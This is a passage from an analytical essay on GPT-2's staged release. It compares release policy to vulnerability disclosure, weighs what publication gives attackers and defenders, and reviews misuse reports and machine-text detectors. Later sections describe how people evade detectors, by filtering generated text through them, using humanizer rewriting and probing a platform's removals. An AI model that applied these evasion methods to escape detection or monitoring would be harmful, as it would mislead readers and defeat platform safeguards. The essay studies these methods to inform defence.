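In *OpenGPT-2* (2019), Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues described the delay in releasing GPT-2 as a security strategy that relied on the model being hard to copy, and they released their own copy. The analogy with vulnerability disclosure holds well here. Keeping a vulnerability secret protects users only until an attacker finds the same flaw, and withholding GPT-2 could work only until somebody else published an equivalent model.

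EFF and Zelikman agreed that no set number of months would solve the problem, but they drew opposite conclusions. Zelikman would have supported a fixed delay if he had believed lawmakers and AI researchers could deal with the implications in that time. He did not, so he wanted OpenAI to withhold the model and share it only with some non-profit institutions, under contracts for specific research. Although he expected a copy to appear online within a few months anyway, he thought the decision to withhold it gave lawmakers some opportunity to respond and made people discuss the problem while the stakes were still fairly low. EFF thought that withholding the model for those months would mostly keep independent researchers from understanding the risk.

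EFF's claim that a delay could not lower the risk is harder to test. A delay can postpone harm, but it reduces the harm that follows the release only if someone uses the time to prepare. In March 2019, anyone who wanted to misuse the full model had to train a copy first, which Howard guessed would take another organization at least a couple of months.

A group at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned versions of GPT-2 on white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist and anarchist texts, and showed that they could write propaganda for each ideology. Researchers at Cornell measured how credible people found GPT-2's articles, and OpenAI trained a detector, although it did not think the detector was accurate enough to use alone. This work helped people understand the danger but did not remove most of it.

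By November, OpenAI had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing but had found no instances of misuse. The lack of known misuse is some evidence against EFF's prediction that the risk would only increase. It is weak evidence that the delay worked, because people may have had little interest in misusing GPT-2 at all. It also could not show whether releasing the full model was safe, because OpenAI had not yet released that model during the months it was watching for misuse. Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, doubted in 2019 that staged release was much use for work that others could easily repeat, but thought it might set a precedent, according to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* (2026).

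### Howard's case for a warning

Howard defended part of the analogy without relying on a patch. He noted that people working on language models had been warning about their misuse for some time. The public could in theory have prepared, but most people did not take the danger seriously until OpenAI demonstrated a model that could write convincing text. If OpenAI had released the full model on the same day, attackers would have received the tool just as everyone else started to pay attention. This was why Howard compared a release without warning to a zero-day.

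The comparison is loose because GPT-2 had neither a vendor nor a patch, so strictly it was as much a zero-day in November as in February. Howard's argument makes sense if public preparation replaces the patch. In that case, the announcement itself gave people some protection, and the delay gave them time to act on it. This also partly answers EFF, which wanted society to know about the risk, because OpenAI had disclosed it, though without giving most researchers the means to investigate.

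Howard was just as concerned about the harm that withholding the model could do. He thought the most likely serious attacker was a foreign government that wanted to expand its disinformation campaigns and could afford to train its own copy. The only practical defense he could see was for people to use similar models to identify and counter the disinformation. He expected this to work better if a large community took part, as in Wikipedia or open-source software. If the model were withheld, people who could not afford to train a large model would have to make decisions about a technology they had never been able to try.

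In vulnerability disclosure, the software vendor receives the full technical report at the start and uses it to write a patch, which users only have to install. With GPT-2, the people who needed a warning were often the ones who would have to develop the defenses. OpenAI could not keep the model from possible attackers without also keeping it from most of these defenders.

OpenAI reduced the conflict somewhat by publishing the smaller models and, in May, text generated by all four sizes, with about 250,000 samples for each model and setting. Researchers could use the samples to study what the largest model wrote and to train detectors, but they could not retrain that model for a new purpose, as an attacker with a copy might. A security researcher makes a similar compromise by withholding an exploit but publishing what is needed to recognize the attack.

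### Early access and warnings to those affected

The analogy holds best for steps that can help even without a patch, such as giving some people early access. CERT/CC generally shares a vulnerability before publication with anyone it trusts who "can contribute to the solution", which may include vendors whose own products do not have the flaw. OpenAI applied a similar principle in its partnership-based sharing with researchers who were trying to prepare society for systems like GPT-2.

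By August, OpenAI had agreements letting four research organizations study both the 774M model, which it was just releasing, and the full model, which it was still withholding from the public. Cornell University studied how easily machine-written disinformation misled people. The Middlebury group looked at how terrorists and extremists might use the model. Researchers at the University of Oregon developed tests for bias, and a team at the University of Texas at Austin studied whether detectors could still recognize text from versions of GPT-2 fine-tuned on a specialized subject.

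OpenAI shared the models under a non-commercial legal agreement, and published the agreement so that other organizations could use it for their own models. It promised to consider the partners' findings before releasing anything larger, and there is some evidence that it did. OpenAI said it was more inclined to release the full model because Cornell's credibility ratings were barely higher for it than for the 774M model.

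The agreements partly met EFF's request for academic access, but OpenAI gave access to only a few researchers, whom it chose itself. These researchers received the model to measure what it could do, whereas a vendor receives a vulnerability report so that it can fix the flaw. None of the four partners ran an email service or a social network that it could change to protect a large number of people, so their findings would help only if somebody else acted on them.

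OpenAI also had to coordinate with other developers who had the same capability. Security researchers face the same problem, since when several of them have found a flaw, any one of them can end the delay by publishing it. OpenAI had some success with this coordination. Hugging Face, a company that develops language software, released its own work in stages, and the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI did the same with Grover, a similar text generator.

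But these conversations were difficult. According to OpenAI, developers had to speak frankly about systems they considered proprietary, and they often didn't know whom to contact at another organization or how to discuss research that was still secret. Gokaslan and colleagues tried several times to ask GPT-2's creators about details of the model and its evaluation, without success. Software researchers can usually find a vendor's reporting address or ask CERT/CC to help. AI developers had no common system like this, and it would have been hard to cover a whole field with separate conversations and contracts.

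Warning the people an attack may harm is another step that does not require a patch. According to Solaiman and colleagues, OpenAI promised to alert affected parties if misuse appeared, and this was the part of its plan closest to security practice. An email provider that learned spammers were using GPT-2 could look for their messages and block the accounts that sent them, even though it could do nothing about the model.

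OpenAI reported no misuse that would have called for such an alert, so the commitment was never really tested. To keep it, OpenAI would have had to notice the misuse, which is difficult when people run a model on their own computers, and find the right person to tell. It had begun to address the second problem in May, when it invited organizations that language models might affect to contact it through an online form. In coordinated disclosure, the researcher has to find the vendor, but here the organizations had to contact OpenAI, so the form could reach only those that already suspected they were at risk.

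## What publication gives attackers

Withholding GPT-2 could protect people only from attackers who were able to use the model but not to build it themselves. It would only delay anyone who could build the same model.

Shevlane and Dafoe developed this point into a general framework in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*. They asked about the "security value of disclosure", meaning whether publishing research that people could misuse increases or reduces misuse overall. Half of the framework deals with what attackers gain and half with what defenders gain.

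Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately limited their question to intentional harm, leaving aside careless users, unsafe defects and wider effects such as unemployment or military instability. They also left out benefits unrelated to security, such as economic growth and scientific progress. By November 2019, for example, programmers were using GPT-2 to correct grammar and complete computer code, and neither use would count in the framework. Even if publishing a model helps attackers more than defenders, its other benefits may still justify the release.

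### What attackers would have anyway

Counterfactual possession means that an attacker would have gained the knowledge even without the publication. The attacker might discover it independently, get it from another attacker, or read it in another research group's paper.

Independent discovery depends on who has the necessary skill and money. GPT-2's methods were already public, so there was little to discover. The new finding was how well it worked to train a larger model on more text. Howard thought this finding was the valuable part, because in the history of technology, showing that a problem can be solved has usually been harder than doing the engineering. If he was right, OpenAI gave capable attackers the most useful knowledge in February, and withholding the weights only meant that they had to pay to train their own model.

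One capable group of attackers can supply many others. Model weights are easy to pass on because they are a file, and people can also share tools built around a model. Solaiman and colleagues found that programmers had already made and shared software for running GPT-2 on Reddit and Discord, where many malicious groups organize.

Some critics of OpenAI's delay in releasing GPT-2 pointed out that governments could rebuild the model anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe replied that researchers should consider all the likely wrongdoers, not just the most capable ones. Many smaller groups lack the staff and computing power to train a model, even if a government's disinformation unit may need no help.

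An attacker who obtains research must also be able to understand and apply it. Shevlane and Dafoe divide this ability into several parts. Attackers have to notice the research, which news coverage made likely in GPT-2's case. They may also need things the publication does not contain. Even the complete GPT-2 model would not have given a propagandist social media accounts, an audience or a way to keep the text on a chosen message.

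In 2019, some people objected that GPT-2's text was too hard to control to be useful for disinformation. Within months, researchers had released Grover and Salesforce's CTRL, two text generators that let the user specify details such as an article's title. Shevlane and Dafoe concluded that researchers should judge a model by the family of models likely to follow it rather than by its own weaknesses.

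Attackers can sometimes use defensive research too. When OpenAI released its detector for GPT-2 text, Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that people could use it to find out which texts would escape detection.

### The Goldilocks zone

Publication helps some attackers much more than others. Those with very little skill cannot use the research, and the most skilled could have produced it themselves. Attackers in between gain the most, because they can apply the research but could not have produced it. Shevlane and Dafoe called this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone".

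Publication helps a wider range of attackers when the knowledge is hard to discover or easy to use. If only a handful of the world's best scientists could have made a discovery, even very capable attackers gain from reading about it. Publishing a ready-made exploit also helps attackers with almost no expertise, since they can run it.

An AI publication may contain an idea, code and weights, and each has its own zone.

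| What the developer publishes | Who gains most | GPT-2 in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| The scientific idea | Skilled groups that had not quite reached it themselves | Paper published in February |
| Code | Less skilled groups, since experts can write their own from the paper | Code for generating text published in February, training code withheld |
| Weights | Groups that cannot afford to train the model | Released in four steps from February to November |

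OpenAI therefore helped the most capable groups first. A well-funded laboratory, or a government with one, could start work from the paper in February, while people who could run a large model but not train it had to wait until November. This order made sense if OpenAI was mainly worried about spammers and online harassers. It offered much less protection against the foreign government that Howard considered the most likely serious attacker, because a government could easily pay for the training.

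### What it cost to copy GPT-2

The day after OpenAI announced GPT-2, Howard estimated the price of training it. OpenAI had trained GPT-2's predecessor for a month on eight graphics processors (GPUs). GPT-2 had about ten times as many parameters, so Howard assumed it would need 80 GPUs for a month. Renting a server with eight GPUs cost about $5,300 a month, so the total would be around $50,000, though trial and error might double it. Someone who could wait ten months could instead buy eight GPUs and a computer to hold them for about $20,000.

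Howard's figure of $50,000 was close to what OpenAI probably spent. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy calculated that OpenAI's training run took seven days on 32 of Google's AI chips and cost about $43,000 (quoted in Willison, 2026). Neither figure includes salaries or failed attempts.

In August 2019 Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, a fellow master's student at Brown, showed that outsiders who had never worked on language models could replicate GPT-2. They adapted the code that Grover's developers had published, and collected their own training text by following links from Reddit, as OpenAI had done. Training used about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google provided through a research program. On most datasets they tried, their model predicted text about as well as OpenAI's. Gokaslan and colleagues released it as OpenGPT-2, arguing that "an overwhelming number of interested parties" could have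 done the same.

That was probably too strong. The students had free computing power and worked with experienced researchers at a leading university, and most spammers have neither advantage. The work could also be frustrating. *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, a first-person account of another attempt, describes Google's software documentation as a maze of overlapping and confusing articles. OpenGPT-2 showed that the model could be copied by trained programmers with a moderate budget, a large group but far from everyone.

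The students also copied GPT-2 rather than discovering it independently. They had OpenAI's paper, the software OpenAI used to break text into pieces for the model, and Grover's code. Their success shows how much others had already published by August, but not what attackers could have achieved if OpenAI had published nothing.

Each copy also made the next one easier. The students published their training text as well as the model, and by 2023 people were downloading the text nearly 500,000 times a month, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes viral* (2023).

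By January 2026, Karpathy could spend $73 and about three hours training a model that scored higher than GPT-2 on a set of standard tests. The cost had fallen roughly 600-fold in seven years, or by a factor of about 2.5 each year. At that rate, an attacker with only a tenth of the money needed to train a model could afford it after about two and a half years. Withholding weights that are expensive to reproduce can therefore work for a while, but it gives less protection each year.

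### The attackers OpenAI looked for

Solaiman and colleagues divided possible attackers into three tiers. The lowest tier consisted of people with little skill or money, who might act out of ideology or curiosity. The middle tier consisted of programmers able to build a malicious product, such as a tool for posting spam. The top tier consisted of advanced persistent threats, the security term for skilled, well-funded groups, often working for a state, that pursue a target for a long time.

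The middle tier best fits the Goldilocks zone for GPT-2's weights, because these programmers could have connected the model to a spam tool but many could not have afforded to train it. People in the lowest tier would have gained once somebody built an easy interface. Solaiman and colleagues expected someone to eventually offer such a service for machine-written text, citing the example of LOIC, a simple program that lets unskilled users flood a website with traffic.

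To check for misuse of GPT-2, OpenAI monitored websites and anonymous forums where people had previously spread disinformation or organized hate movements. It found some discussion of misusing the model, apparently prompted by news coverage, but this discussion had declined by mid-May. Participants showed little understanding of machine learning. A few stated explicit plans, but OpenAI found nobody clearly sharing malicious code. By November, it judged that the lower tiers of attackers were a less immediate threat than it had thought.

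This is useful evidence about people who discuss their plans in public, but it is almost no evidence about state-backed groups, which keep their plans private. OpenAI knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models, and admitted that it could not devote significant resources to fighting state-backed attackers.

OpenAI admitted that "security through obscurity" was no longer a valid strategy for GPT-2, because it had described the model and released smaller versions, so motivated people could reproduce the rest. Solaiman and colleagues still expected staged release to affect low- and middle-tier attackers. The two statements are consistent because staged release can delay attackers who cannot reproduce the model themselves. But those attackers had shown little sign of doing anything with the smaller models they already had.

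### How much the largest model added

The marginal risk of releasing the 1.5B model was the harm it made possible beyond what people could already do, particularly with the 774M model OpenAI had released in August. The Cornell tests are the best evidence on this.

Sarah Kreps of Cornell and Miles McCain gave three sizes of GPT-2 the opening of a real *New York Times* article. They generated 20 continuations with each model and picked the three or four most readable. Readers found the stories from the 355M model credible about 66% of the time. They found those from the 774M and 1.5B models credible about 75% of the time, which was statistically similar to the real article. One story from the 774M model did better than the real article and the stories from the 1.5B model.

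Hand-picking stories can hide how often a model writes nonsense, so Kreps and McCain repeated the test without hand-picking. They used 300 stories from each model, and a program removed stray advertisements. For each model, 200 people read one story each and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. The average credibility score was 6.07 for the 355M model, 6.72 for the 774M model and 6.91 for the 1.5B model. The difference between the two larger models was not statistically significant, though Kreps and McCain expected that it would be with more readers.

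The largest model's advantage was mostly in its best stories. Nineteen of the 200 readers gave it perfect marks on all three questions, compared with 14 for the 774M model. This could help an attacker who discards the weaker samples, but the hand-picked stories in the earlier test showed no clear advantage for the largest model. Many readers who noticed mistakes explained them away because the story seemed plausible. Some suspected fake news, but none wrote that they thought a machine had produced the story.

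These results support OpenAI's view that the final release added little danger, at least for fake news. They also suggest that the August decision mattered more, because the step from 355M to 774M raised the score by 0.65 points and the final step raised it by only 0.19. Kreps and McCain reported these scores in October, after the August decision had been made.

However, all the stories in the second experiment continued the same article, about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship, and nobody tested phishing messages or models fine-tuned for propaganda. A credible story also may not persuade anyone. Kreps, McCain and Brundage (2020) found in *All the News that's Fit to Fabricate* that reading machine-written news did little to change people's views on policy.

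Attackers may try to produce so much noise that citizens stop listening, instead of trying to change people's minds. Kreps and McCain described this tactic in an article for Brookings, a research institute in Washington. GPT-2 could have increased the noise considerably. An attacker using this tactic needs text that is easy to produce more than text that is good, so credibility scores may leave out much of the risk, including the risk from the smaller models.

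### Whether to count what others will publish

Attackers may get the same knowledge even if a paper is never published, which Shevlane and Dafoe call counterfactual possession. Of the three ways this can happen, they thought researchers should ignore one, publication by other researchers. Researchers often argue that publishing is harmless because another group will soon publish the same thing, or because earlier papers already contain most of it. Shevlane and Dafoe wanted them to ask instead, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?"

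When several laboratories have the same dangerous result, each can argue that the others will publish, so its own restraint would be pointless. If they all think this way, they all publish, even if each would have preferred that nobody did.

Withholding a model does much more to keep it from attackers when other laboratories also hold back, because attackers need only one copy. Suppose six groups have a model, and each has a hypothetical 10% chance of publishing it within the next few months, whatever the others do. The chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9^6, or about 47%. If one group decides not to publish, this falls only to about 41%, and honest users still lose access to that group's work. If all six adopt a norm that reduces each one's chance to 2%, the total falls to about 11%.

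In 2019 other developers showed some restraint. None of the groups that had told OpenAI about their own copies of GPT-2 by August had released a full-size version. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, had announced that he would publish a copy but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. According to OpenAI, the Israeli company AI21 Labs released only a version of its text generator the same size as the public versions of GPT-2 and Grover. Then the Brown students, who believed that release was safer, published their model, and this one group's decision ended an informal norm that had lasted about six months.

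Shevlane and Dafoe's question is useful to a laboratory deciding what practice to promote, especially if others are likely to follow its example, as some followed OpenAI's, but it is a poor way to predict what a particular release will do. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that the effect of one group's decision often depends on what others decide, and that OpenAI did not know before announcing GPT-2 whether or how soon others would publish similar models. They wanted laboratories to talk to each other more, which would make shared restraint and accurate predictions easier.

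Shevlane and Dafoe also should have treated the argument from earlier publications more carefully. If somebody has already released an equivalent model, withholding another copy protects nobody, whatever rule the field should have followed. This was roughly OpenAI's position in November. But when each release is slightly more capable than the last, every developer can say that its own release adds little, even though together the releases may greatly increase risk. It then makes sense to ask what would happen if every developer reasoned this way.

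### How people have misused later models

The best evidence on later misuse concerns models far more capable than GPT-2. Most of it comes from OpenAI's reports on people who misused ChatGPT. Because ChatGPT runs on OpenAI's computers and users never receive the weights, OpenAI can watch for misuse and close accounts. The reports can show whether people wanted to use language models for the harms OpenAI named in 2019, but they contain little evidence of how much publishing the weights helps attackers.

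All four of those harms have since occurred in some form. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, a report OpenAI published in February 2026, describes scammers who impersonated real lawyers and the FBI's internet crime center. They offered to recover money their targets had lost in earlier scams, then charged them fees. The FBI had issued a public warning about the same scheme. A second group, probably in Cambodia, used a chatbot alongside human operators in a romance scam aimed at Indonesian men. Its messages suggested that it was taking in thousands of dollars a day, though OpenAI could not verify this.

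The romance scammers are a good example of people in the Goldilocks zone. With some technical advice from ChatGPT, they could connect an AI model to a messaging system, but they probably could not have trained one. However, they did not need published weights, because they could buy access to a model until OpenAI banned them.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) described a case of comment spam that apparently came from the Philippines. OpenAI's October 2025 report of the same title described Chinese-language accounts that had used ChatGPT for help with phishing. The October report found that attackers were mostly adding AI to their existing ways of working instead of designing new ones around it.

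Faked social media posts have been common but have usually had little effect. OpenAI rates influence operations on a six-point scale, and few have scored above 2. Posts from one operation rated 2 often drew replies only from the operation's own accounts. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) found no evidence that a Chinese campaign against American data centers had spread meaningfully beyond its own activity. A Russian campaign built around a fake institute reached the low end of category 3, although most of its posts got few views, according to Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation*.

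Two operations that OpenAI disclosed in October 2026, in *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, did much better and were the first that OpenAI considered high-impact. An Iranian one, which OpenAI rated 4, invented at least seven journalists and placed almost 100 articles in about a dozen small and medium-sized outlets. This is close to the misleading news that OpenAI had worried about in 2019, though readers often hardly reacted to the articles. OpenAI rated a Russian operation in Latin America 5. Johnson (2026) reported in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media* that it spread a fake recording about water supplies in La Paz, which the Bolivian government had to deny publicly.

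Even the Russian operation did not depend mainly on machine-written text. In *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, Antoniuk (2026) reported that the operation ran a fake research center whose local employees wrote much of what it published, apparently without knowing who they were working for. In February, OpenAI had noticed that some posts from a Russian network received tens of thousands of views while others from the same AI-generated batch received almost none. The posting account's popularity seemed to matter more than the text. A text generator still gives a propagandist only part of what a campaign needs, as GPT-2 did.

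OpenAI sees only what people do with its own products, and it chooses which cases to publish, so these reports cannot show how common misuse is. The FBI's warning and the Bolivian denial confirm that some of the schemes were real, but not that AI made them more harmful.

When a model's weights are published, attackers can run it privately, where no company can see their requests or close their accounts. One case suggests how this helps them. A ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The user's later reports suggested that the campaign went ahead without ChatGPT. They also described wider operations with hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and AI models running on the operators' own computers. According to Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI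 says* (2026), the plans included a large operation that relied partly on Chinese open-weight models.

An organization of that size could probably have obtained a suitable model even if nobody had published one, so open weights may have saved it only money and effort. They would make more difference to a small criminal group that has been banned from a company's models and cannot train its own. Such a group is also much harder to observe once it runs a model on its own computers.

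## What publication gives defenders

Publishing research can also reduce misuse if defenders learn something new from it and can act on it. Shevlane and Dafoe set out the conditions for this, and describe what attackers gain, in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*. A typical software vulnerability meets most of these conditions because the vendor can act on the report, while machine-written text meets fewer.

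### What defenders learn and whether they can use it

Publication doesn't help defenders who already had the knowledge or could easily have worked it out. Shevlane and Dafoe pointed out that the defenders against AI misuse are sometimes large technology companies. Facebook employed many AI researchers and spent heavily on technical ways to stop abuse of its platform, so it was more likely than most attackers to make the relevant discovery itself.

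A publication can also warn people, which is most useful when a technology has many hidden weaknesses, as software does, and nobody knows which one an attacker will find. If a technology has one obvious misuse, defenders probably expect it already. The alarm over GPT-2 was therefore partly redundant for specialists, though less so for the wider public, which Howard thought had ignored earlier warnings.

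Shevlane and Dafoe next ask how many more people will work on a solution because of the publication, and whether an effective solution exists. A small change may remove the weakness, or the weakness may be part of how the whole system works. Detecting an attack helps only if it lets defenders stop the attacker or discourages others from trying. Some attacks are powerful enough to overwhelm any defense.

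Finally, the solution has to reach the people at risk. The owner of a website can protect every visitor by changing its code once, whereas a new lock or habit protects only the people who adopt it. Similarly, an email provider can protect all its users by filtering machine-written spam, while a campaign to make readers more skeptical protects only those it persuades.

A publication can do well on most of these points and still protect nobody. Hundreds of researchers may start work on a problem that has no solution, or find one that the companies able to use it consider too expensive.

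### Why social habits are harder to fix than code

Shevlane and Dafoe expected AI research to help defenders less than vulnerability reports do, mainly because of the kind of weakness that AI exploits. AI automates activities that normally take human intelligence, such as talking, writing or playing poker. It can therefore replace a person wherever people interact remotely, including by phone, by email, on social media and in online banking. The weakness is often an ordinary way of organizing social life.

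After a fraud like the one with the chief executive's faked voice, a company could tell its staff to call back before sending any money. But every other company would have to adopt the same rule, and staff would have to follow it even when the boss sounded impatient. Shevlane and Dafoe objected that software for detecting artificial voices, which might seem more like a patch, could require surveillance of phone calls and a lot of computing power, and would sometimes flag real conversations. Companies might decide that these drawbacks outweighed the benefits.

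Computer security has the same difficulty when it depends on people. Software makers can patch a program remotely, but they have trouble persuading users to choose safe passwords.

Shevlane and Dafoe were describing the average case. They expected some technical, institutional or behavioral defense to work against many misuses of AI, and argued only that researchers cannot assume one will. Their argument is weakest where a few companies control the channel an attacker uses, as email providers do with phishing.

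### The case for releasing Grover and CTRL

Two teams that published large text generators in 2019 thought openness would help defenders more than attackers, and both borrowed the argument from computer security.

Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI built Grover to write fake news. Given a headline, a date and the name of a news site, it wrote a matching article and could also invent an author. People rated the trustworthiness of human-written propaganda articles at 2.19 out of 3 and that of Grover's rewrites at 2.42. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) presented the project in *Defending Against Neural Fake News* as threat modeling, the security practice of studying a system from an attacker's point of view to prepare defenses. They argued that if developers kept generators private, there would be "little recourse against adversarial attacks".

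Rowan Zellers, the lead author, gave his reasons at more length that July in The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover*. He thought Grover could do little damage yet, because its articles were imperfect and an attacker would need a lot of human labor to keep them on message. Training the largest version cost only about $35,000, so a serious attacker would probably train a bigger model instead. But defenders needed the weights to study attacks and build detectors. Zellers considered letting researchers test the model through a website without releasing the weights, but expected this either to fail to stop misuse or to hinder research.

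Zellers's argument about cost overlooks attackers who could run Grover but could not afford to train it. His team was more cautious than the argument suggests. It checked every researcher who applied for the largest model and published that model only in September, after others had released large models. Zellers disliked this process because it took time and his team had made up the rules alone. He wanted the whole field to agree on norms that would discourage releasing attacks without defenses, and suggested that reviewers might study a smaller model and vote on whether to publish the full weights.

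In September 2019, the business software company Salesforce released CTRL, which had 1.63 billion parameters and was the largest language model then available to the public. Users controlled its style and subject with keywords, and could make up a web address to specify the news outlet, date and topic of an article. According to Shevlane and Dafoe, Salesforce's chief scientist, Richard Socher, had first criticized OpenAI's delay, arguing that such models were not dangerous. When he announced CTRL, he accepted that they were dangerous, but treated the danger as a reason for openness. Salesforce's *Introducing a Conditional Transformer Language Model for Controllable Generation* compared the release to information security research, in which researchers need access to tools to "expose and guard against potentially malicious use cases".

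| Model | Early access to the largest version | Largest version public | Help for defenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Four partner organizations by August 2019 | November 2019 | Text samples and detectors |
| Grover | More than 30 research teams by July 2019 | September 2019 | A detector built from the model |
| CTRL | None beyond outside review | September 2019, at once | A tool for tracing the likely sources of a text |

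*CTRL* (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, 2019) describes several precautions taken when Salesforce released the model. Experts at the Partnership on AI, an industry and research group, reviewed the release beforehand, and the team tried to imagine how people might misuse the model. The team also published a code of conduct, which it acknowledged had no legal force, and asked users to email it about how they were using the model. Attackers were unlikely to write in, and Salesforce could not take back the weights.

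The source-tracing tool estimated which parts of CTRL's training data a text most resembled. For the sentence "Global warming is a lie." it listed three Reddit forums, including one for conspiracy theories. Keskar and colleagues warned that this did not measure whether a statement was true. It also did not show whether a machine had written it. Salesforce therefore gave defenders a model to study but left them to develop the defense, much as a security researcher might publish an exploit and leave others to write the patch. The comparison with security research suits Grover better, because its developers published a detector with it.

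### Whether detectors needed the published models

Detectors offer a fairly direct test of the claim that defenders need access to generators. Zellers and colleagues concluded that the best defense against Grover was Grover itself. They turned it into a detector by training it on 5,000 articles it had generated and 5,000 written by people, then tested it on 8,000 other articles, half of each kind. It classified 92% correctly, compared with 73% for the best detectors built from other models and the 50% expected from guessing.

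The detector's size relative to the generator also mattered. The medium-sized Grover classified only 79.5% of articles correctly when the largest Grover had written the fakes, but accuracy rose above 98% when the detector was larger than the generator. This is a good reason to give defenders the strongest model available. It also undermines part of Zellers's case, because he expected serious attackers to train models larger than Grover, and a detector built from Grover would then be smaller than the generator.

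OpenAI's work cast doubt on whether defenders needed the generator. The detector it released in November was based on RoBERTa, a language model not designed to generate text, and recognized text from the largest GPT-2 with about 95% accuracy. Solaiman and colleagues found that RoBERTa consistently made a better detector than a GPT-2 model of the same size, and noted that this partly contradicted the Grover team's conclusion.

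The RoBERTa detector needed examples of text from the model it was meant to detect. When OpenAI trained it on text from the smallest GPT-2, it was 79.3% accurate on text from the largest. Training it on the largest model's own text raised this to 96.0%. But OpenAI had published samples from all four sizes in May, so outside researchers could have built a similar detector without the withheld weights. These results support publishing samples more clearly than publishing the model's weights.

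Weights become more useful to defenders once attackers start retraining the model, because existing detectors can catch much less of the text from retrained versions. When OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews, the share of machine-written text caught by a simpler detector it had built earlier fell from 92.7% to 70.2%. OpenAI attributed about half of the fall to the reviews being shorter than the original samples. The Middlebury group found a steeper drop with Grover, which could identify ordinary GPT-2 news articles with 96% accuracy but recognized only a small percentage of the texts from versions of GPT-2 that the group had retrained on extremist writing.

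Researchers without the weights can't run experiments like these and must rely on someone who has them to publish samples from retrained models, as OpenAI did with the Amazon reviews. Retraining makes detection harder, but Solaiman and colleagues also found that their later detector was better at detecting text from retrained models if its training examples included text that GPT-2 had produced in several ways.

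### When a detector protects anyone

A detector protects people only once someone uses it where they read. Zellers and colleagues suggested that online platforms use such a detector to scan news articles as they arrive, much as YouTube scans videos for pornography. This could protect all of a platform's users without asking them to change their habits.

For a detector to help, machine authorship also has to be a useful sign of harm. Some news sites use software to fill in templates and publish accurate stories, and people can write lies by hand. A detector is useful against fake product reviews, because reviews are supposed to come from customers, but less useful on a site where many honest people write with the help of a language model.

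False alarms can make even an accurate detector impractical. Suppose 1% of a platform's 10,000 posts are machine-written, and its detector misclassifies 5% of each kind of post, human and machine. It will catch 95 of the 100 machine-written posts but also flag 495 of the 9,900 that people wrote, so only about one flag in six will be correct. Tests with equal numbers of human and machine texts, like Grover's and OpenAI's, don't reveal this problem. Zellers and colleagues wanted people to review the results because of false alarms, and the project's web page, *Grover* (2019), warned that the detector's accuracy might fall in practice.

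A detector that misses most machine-written text can still be valuable if it almost never flags human writing. In the Middlebury tests, Grover labeled nearly all the human-written extremist texts correctly. The Middlebury group argued that if Grover flagged even one or two percent of the posts from a particular network, investigators would have good reason to suspect a language model. For example, a detector that caught 2% of machine-written posts and wrongly flagged 0.1% of human ones would flag about 20 of 1,000 posts from an automated network, compared with one in 1,000 from ordinary users. This would help a company looking for organized campaigns, but a reader could not use it to decide whether to trust a particular article.

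Attackers can also generate many articles, run them through the detector and publish only those that pass. Grover's developers tried this and found that the remaining articles were harder to detect, unless the detector could train on many of them first. The method had not worked well on very long texts in the team's earlier experiments. Shevlane and Dafoe compared this filtering to a disease evolving to escape the immune system, and thought it was one reason not to make detectors freely available.

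However, keeping a detector private may not work for long. Attackers can post different texts and see which ones the platform removes, just as Swire's hackers could keep testing a program until they found a way in. Secrecy does slow them down, especially if the platform can notice and block accounts that are testing the detector. But it also prevents outside researchers from checking how often the detector flags innocent people.

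### How well detectors work now

Detectors have become very good at recognizing AI-written text when no one has tried to disguise it. In 2026 the research group Epoch AI tested three commercial detectors, Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai. The Decoder reported that the detectors missed at most 0.7% of the passages that language models had written from simple prompts. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the 495 test passages that people had written before ChatGPT existed, and Originality.ai flagged 19 (3.8%).

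*IdeaLens* (2026) describes a larger check for false alarms, using 10,000 web pages from April 2019. Three detectors flagged no pages and a fourth flagged one (0.01%). At a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, the platform in the earlier example would wrongly flag about one post instead of 495.

Detectors differ widely in accuracy. Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago compared the same three commercial products with an open-source detector based on RoBERTa. According to BFI's summary, *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), Pangram made almost no errors, while the open-source detector flagged up to 78% of human writing as machine-written. A school or small website that relied on the free tool could do more harm than good.

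Even the best detectors do worse when somebody tries to evade them. Epoch AI found that detection rates dropped when a language model imitated a particular author's style. The tests in *IdeaLens* included 3,592 machine-written texts that tools called "humanizers" had rewritten to look human. Four detectors caught 96% to 100% of the unaltered machine-written texts but only 71% to 95% of the rewritten ones.

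*Humanized but Still True?* (2026) cites tests from the *ARB* (2026) benchmark in which two open detectors, at a false-alarm rate of 1%, caught 91–94% of text that came directly from a model but only 15–31% of human text that a model had rewritten. These misses matter for defense because a propagandist could write one message and have a model reword it for hundreds of fake accounts. Some people would not count them as misses, since a person wrote the original.

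Chicago Booth reported that the commercial detectors also lost accuracy on passages of fewer than 50 words. Many spam comments and social media posts are that short, so detectors are less useful against two of the misuses OpenAI named in 2019 than against fake news articles.

This progress is hard to credit to the release of GPT-2's or Grover's weights, because companies that sell detectors can collect training text from any model they can use, including models whose weights are private. Early releases may have helped researchers learn how to build detectors, but the accuracy of today's detectors does not show that defenders needed the releases.

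### Preparing from a warning and samples

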